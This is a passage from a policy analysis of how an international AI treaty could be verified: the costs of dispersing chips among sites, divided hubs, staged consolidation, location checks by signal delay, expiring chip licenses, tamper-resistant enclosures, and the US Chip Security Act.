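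Data residency laws, which require certain data to stay within a country or region, mostly restrict foreign hubs. Russia, for example, requires companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases in Russia, and the EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the bloc. A domestic hub satisfies such laws as well as many small domestic sites would. Small sites have a legal advantage only when a rule requires data to stay on an institution's own premises, as it may for a hospital's or defense contractor's records.

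Scher and colleagues reply that remote use is already normal, since cloud customers rent chips they never see. The evidence mostly supports them. In 2026, for the first time in Uptime's annual survey, outside facilities and cloud services held a larger share of companies' computing work than their own data centers did. But Uptime calculates this share by counting facilities, not capacity, and Donnellan and colleagues add that companies' own sites remain central to their plans.

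The reply is weaker for the owners whom the rule would force to move. Companies that were comfortable with the cloud have had years to move to it, so those that still run their own chips are more likely to have a reason, such as confidential data, a machine that needs an immediate response, or distrust of the providers. The draft's threshold of 16 chips protects some of them, because two servers can run a modest model on site for a hospital or a factory.

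### The yearly cost for 100,000 chips

The table shows how much more each dispersed layout costs than a single hub, in millions of dollars a year. Each cell gives a central estimate followed by a range. The hub costs about $940 million a year, of which $775 million is for the chips.

| Extra cost per year ($ millions) | 10 sites of 10,000 | 100 sites of 1,000 | 1,000 sites of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
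| Electricity | 0 (0 to 17) | 50 (11 to 77) | 56 (11 to 85) |
| Staff and guards | 15 (5 to 30) | 70 (20 to 110) | 90 (23 to 790) |
| Buildings | 0 (0 to 7) | 15 (0 to 37) | 15 (0 to 37) |
| Chips left idle | 10 (0 to 40) | 43 (0 to 150) | 135 (0 to 400) |
| Total, rounded | 25 (5 to 95) | 180 (30 to 370) | 300 (35 to 1,300) |
| Share of the hub's cost | 3% | 19% | 32% |

These totals rest on four assumptions:

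- **Electricity.** The two smaller layouts have the European PUE for their size and pay 2 cents more per kilowatt-hour. The low figures use the gap of 0.16 in PUE and no difference in price, and the high figures use 4 cents.
- **Staff.** Everyone costs $100,000 a year. At the smallest sites, the central figure assumes shared technicians and the high figure assumes a guard and a technician at all hours.
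- **Buildings.** Construction costs $11 million per megawatt, which owners write off over 15 years. Sites of 1,000 chips or fewer cost 20% more per megawatt, with a range from nothing to 50%.
- **Idle chips.** The central figures assume one-chip jobs and no sharing between sites. The low figures assume a dispatcher, and the high figures assume that every job needs 16 chips.

The high totals assume the worst case for every item, so the true cost is probably lower. The building premium has the weakest evidence, because published benchmarks mostly compare locations rather than sizes, but it is too small to change the ranking. Staffing and idle chips make up most of the added cost in the smallest layout, and both depend on what the treaty allows. Requiring guards at every site or banning dispatchers would push the cost towards the top of the range.

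Ordinary users therefore lose very little when the chips are split among ten sites of 10,000. With a hundred sites of 1,000, the loss is substantial but bearable, and far below the value of the work the chips do. With a thousand sites of 100, employing the number of inspectors estimated earlier would cost more than all these losses combined if the inspectors had to live on site.

The estimate treats every layout as new, although most AI chips are already in large halls. Dispersing an existing hub would also empty a building that cost about $1.1 billion, and its owner would want compensation. The parties would have to fill the hall with other computers or remove its electrical equipment, so that a violator couldn't gather the chips there again.

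For chips not yet installed, splitting them among small sites could save money if those sites get power sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late costs a 100 MW American data center about $543 million over its lifetime, which equals three years of the extra costs of running 100 small sites. A 1 MW site can often use spare capacity on the local network, while a 100 MW hub may wait years for a grid connection. The advantage disappears if the hub already has power, or if the small sites have to wait in turn for the same transformers.

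## Would medium-sized sites or tamper-resistant chips avoid the choice?

Medium-sized sites would avoid the heaviest burdens of dispersal, since splitting the chips affects ordinary users little until sites fall below about 10,000 chips. But if the sites can train one model together, other governments would gain only a few more days to respond after an open breach.

### Ten sites, 32 or a hundred

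The table compares four layouts of the 100,000-chip stock. Sites of about 3,100 chips are just small enough that none can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP alone within a year. Their running cost is a rough interpolation between the costs of the layouts on either side in the table.

| | 1 hub of 100,000 | 10 sites of 10,000 | 32 sites of 3,100 | 100 sites of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could satellites find an undeclared site of this size? | Almost certainly | Probably | Doubtful | Probably not |
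| Resident inspectors | 100 | 150 | 160 | 500 |
| Inspection cost per year | $20 million | $30 million | $32 million | $100 million |
| Extra running cost per year | None | $25 million | $90 million | $180 million |
| One site alone reaches 10^26 FLOP in | 12 days | 116 days | 1 year | 3.2 years |
| One site alone reaches 10^25 FLOP in | 28 hours | 12 days | 37 days | 116 days |
| All sites together reach 10^26 FLOP in | 12 days | 18 days | 23 days | 28 days |

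Ten sites of 10,000 chips each do well on every measure except time. They cost about $35 million a year more than a hub, and each is large enough for satellites to watch after the host expels the inspectors. The margin for satellite monitoring is thin, because newer chips do the same work with less power, which makes them harder to spot. The larger problem is that one site alone can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 116 days.

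With a hundred sites of 1,000 chips each, no single site is dangerous under that limit. But this layout costs about $260 million a year more than a hub, and undeclared sites of that size are hard to find. The 32-site layout costs about $100 million more than a hub and has much the same weakness.

If the sites can train together, the three layouts delay an open breach by only about 6, 11 and 16 days compared with a hub. If they can't, a violator has to reunite the chips or wait for one site to finish training alone, and the 32 sites could provide anything from seven weeks to a year. The value of medium sites against an open breach therefore depends mostly on distributed training not working well enough at 10^26 FLOP. They are a better defense against a rebel faction than against an open breach.

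### One hub with separate halls

A second option keeps all the chips on one campus but divides them among halls with no fast links between them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list a similar measure, fixed chip clusters, among the ways to make a large training run impossible. They want to build such limits into the hardware, and they acknowledge that not all such mechanisms are ready to deploy. Separate halls are a cruder version that requires control over the cables but no new chips.

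If the campus had 32 halls of about 3,100 chips each, inspection would take 105 people instead of the 100 at an ordinary hub. The extra five would staff a round-the-clock post to check the cables between halls. Ordinary users would lose almost nothing, because a dispatcher can share their requests among the halls. Only jobs that need more than 3,100 tightly connected chips would be much affected.

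A government that expelled the inspectors would have two ways to use all the halls for one run:

- **Use slow links.** Low-communication training would finish in about 23 days, the same as for 32 distant sites, plus the time needed to set it up.
- **Lay fast links.** Installing and testing a whole cluster takes 26 days in the fastest estimate above, and training adds 12. The racks and power are already in place here, so the work should go faster, but the engineers would need switches and fibre for 100,000 chips.

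The parties can slow the second route by keeping the large switches somewhere else. The first route remains, and the distance between sites hardly affects it. A divided hub therefore delays an open breach about as long as 32 distant sites do, for about $100 million a year less. If distributed training doesn't work, however, the distant sites are much better, because the violator has to move the chips and find a hall for them, while engineers at the hub only have to run cables across a campus.

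The division helps more against secret cheating. Inspectors can look every day for a fast cable between two halls, because it would be inside the site they supervise. A violator who avoids the cable still has to explain why halls that serve separate customers exchange large amounts of data.

A divided hub also remains a single target for governments enforcing the treaty, hostile neighbors and rebel factions alike.

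None of this works well under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Each group could have only 32 chips, and by Sevilla's efficiency rule all the groups together could reach the limit in about 13 hours.

### Largest sites first

MIRI's researchers sketch a third option in their commentary on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Governments would declare and centralize all data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. This staggers the work by size, but the chips would still end up consolidated.

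The advantage is that the deadlines can keep pace with what inspectors can check. Governments could locate the largest data centers within days or weeks, while intelligence agencies need longer to find small ones. Moving the chips could also take longer than finding them, because the receiving sites may have to build more capacity.

Staging gives states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers, as the MIRI researchers acknowledge. A site with 9,000 H100s wouldn't face a deadline until after day 40, and its owner could remove the chips with about ten trucks. Staging also leaves time for a forbidden training run, because a site with just under 100,000 chips could stay off the register until day 40 and would need only 12 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

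That risk is smaller than it looks if the last stage finishes within the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for all clusters. The largest sites would then come under supervision 110 days sooner than the draft requires, and the small ones no later than it requires. A government that plans to cheat will also probably have diverted chips before signing, as the Plan A supplement on covert projects assumes.

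The parties could reduce the risk further by staging the moves and inspections but not the declarations. Every owner would have to declare all clusters, large and small, by day 10, and any cluster missing from the list would be a violation from then on. Verifying most of the small clusters would take months, but an owner who had filed a false declaration would find it harder to blame paperwork if inspectors later found a discrepancy.

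The MIRI researchers cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a precedent for banning only what inspectors can check. The treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and the superpowers went on testing underground for decades. To avoid a similar delay, negotiators who plan to consolidate small clusters later should set the date at the start.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

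If inspectors could supervise a chip wherever it was, its address would matter much less. The simplest measure confirms where it is. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

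Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in fibre, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A cautious inspector would use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of a radio signal through air, and get 1,500 km. Slow equipment only makes the limit looser. An owner can add delay to make a chip seem farther away but can't shorten the signal's travel time to make it seem nearer.

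Timing a chip's responses to a nearby landmark can show that a chip sold to Malaysia hasn't gone to Beijing. It is much less useful for enforcing a layout within one country, because every unexplained millisecond of delay adds 100 to 150 km to the chip's possible distance from the landmark. A landmark inside a hub could confirm that a chip is on the campus, but only if the chip's response time varied by no more than a few microseconds.

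Nvidia already uses a check of this kind. Its Fleet Intelligence tool estimates chips' locations from server data and communication delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that newer cloud providers outside the United States would have to install it. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but has not disclosed how it will penalize customers who don't comply.

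Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, is more doubtful. In March 2026 it called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the mandate, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, but never put this in writing. He said this in an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarized in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement makes his account more believable, but locating chips is far easier when customers cooperate than when a government wants to deceive inspectors.

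Location checks also work only while a chip is switched on and connected. A stolen chip can run in a cluster with no internet connection, and inspectors would see only that it had stopped responding, as a broken chip would. At the 3% annual failure rate assumed earlier, about 600,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips would fail each year, nearly as many as the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China through 2025. Inspectors would have to find out what happened to each chip that stopped responding.

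### Licenses that expire

A usage license would let a chip run only for a set time or number of operations. The chip would then stop or slow down unless the owner loaded a new license signed with the treaty body's secret key. Al Ramiah and colleagues call this offline licensing because the owner can load the license without connecting the chip to the internet.

Licenses address the greatest weakness of a hub, which is that its host can expel the inspectors and start a run the same day. The run could continue only until the current licenses expired. To prevent a run of F FLOP, a site with N chips of speed r would therefore need:

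license period < F / (N × r)

A hub of 100,000 chips would reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days and a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours. A weekly license would let the host complete about 60% of a 10^26 FLOP run before the chips stopped. Licenses that count operations would also limit the run, without relying on a clock that the owner might try to turn back.

A licensed chip can run either a forbidden training run or a chatbot, so inspectors still have to check what the chips are doing. Whoever holds the signing key can also shut down a country's AI services, which brings back the problem of wrongful shutdowns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. However the parties share the key, a government may still distrust a licensing function in chips that a rival's company designed.

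Some of the necessary parts are already common, such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. But licensing for a treaty would have to withstand tampering by a government with its own laboratories, and existing chips weren't built for that. As of late 2026, such licensing is still a proposal. Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip and verification of that license before the chip could connect.

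### Enclosures for existing servers

Owners can't add security circuits to a finished chip, but they can put the server in a protected case. A tamper-evident case shows whether someone has opened it, while a tamper-proof one is meant to keep people out or make the equipment unusable if they get in. A case could also protect the devices that record a server's traffic and power use.

The idea suits the permitted stock because nearly all of it already exists. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists designing and manufacturing suitable enclosures among the problems researchers still have to solve. More broadly, it judges that people will probably be able to get around both on-chip measures and attached devices until research advances substantially.

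Repairs and the number of servers would both make tamper-resistant enclosures difficult to use. In a stock of 100,000 chips with a 3% annual failure rate, technicians would have to open about eight servers a day, and each opening would give someone a chance to interfere. If all the world's frontier AI chips were in eight-chip servers, crews would have to fit about 2.5 million enclosures, or 3,500 a day for two years.

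Evidence of tampering also has to reach someone who can act on it. An alarm would reveal secret cheating, but the risk of detection would not deter a government that has already expelled the inspectors.

### How long would robust versions take?

The most cited time estimates come from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues, which the MIRI researchers use in their commentary on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. The report estimates that developing chip-level controls that are secure against competent states would take two to five years. Less secure versions might work within months. Once a secure design existed, producing new chips with it might take another four years. The MIRI researchers hope that fitting existing chips with it would take one to two years, if governments were already tracking them.

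Adding development and retrofitting gives three to seven years. These estimates are old for a fast-moving field, but the delay hasn't necessarily shortened. When the MIRI researchers reviewed the report more than a year after it appeared, they saw no significant progress and restarted the full two-to-five-year estimate from that point. Nvidia's location tool is progress on the easiest part of the problem but doesn't provide the stronger security that the estimates describe.

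The two-to-five-year estimate also assumes that the state would face serious consequences if inspectors caught it, which deters it from trying anything obvious. A government that has openly left the agreement has already accepted those consequences. It can take chips apart in a laboratory until it finds a way around the controls, then use the same method on as many chips as it needs. Chip-level measures are therefore much more promising against secret cheating than against an open breach, and they don't justify leaving a large working cluster with a host nobody trusts.

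An agreement that starts soon will have to rely on buildings, inspectors and cables for its first years. The parties could agree to review and relax the siting rules once independent teams have tried and failed to break the new chip controls.

### The US Chip Security Act

The most advanced attempt to require any of these measures by law is the US Chip Security Act, which responds to the smuggling of exported chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

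Its supporters now want to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always enacts. The House passed its version of that bill on July 22, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate's version includes the Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it by November 11, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

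Support has grown since then. In November, lawmakers were circulating revised wording, and the House leaders of both parties favored adding chip restrictions to the final bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On December 3, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee also backed the chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The head of an advocacy group that wants tighter rules put the chance of at least a couple of the bills passing at up to 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). As of December 3, the Act had not become law.

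The most detailed recent text is an amendment to the House defense bill from June 28, which Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, proposed. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out these steps:

1. Within 210 days of enactment, the Commerce Department reports to Congress on which security mechanisms it plans to require.
2. Within 270 days, it publishes draft rules.
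3. Within a year, every covered AI chip that leaves the country, or changes hands abroad, must have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it illegally.
4. Within two years, and then annually for three more, the department assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed. It can require them up to two years after an assessment.

The word "mechanism" includes non-technical measures, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site and statements from a trusted company that it still controls the chips, as well as location checks through a landmark server. Commerce can choose among them and vary the choice by region. An earlier draft from August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) required a mechanism that allowed location verification.

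Press accounts make the Act sound stricter than it is in the June text. In a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Act would require chipmakers to track their processors and notify the government of suspected diversion. In the June text, location tracking is one option among several, and Commerce "may" include a reporting duty in its rule. The final wording could be closer to either version.

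Some of the Chip Security Act's weaknesses matter for a future treaty. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, critiques the March text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman points out that "periodic" audits don't have to be unannounced, so a buyer could prepare for them, and that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. The June text keeps both provisions. It also allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants that record to be mandatory because treaty inspectors could use it later.

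The Act would do little to remove the need for siting rules. The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a block on use outside an approved area, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, so it would not mandate expiring licenses that can stop a chip. It also exempts chips in the United States, which has most of the world's advanced AI computing clusters. A treaty would have to cover those chips first.
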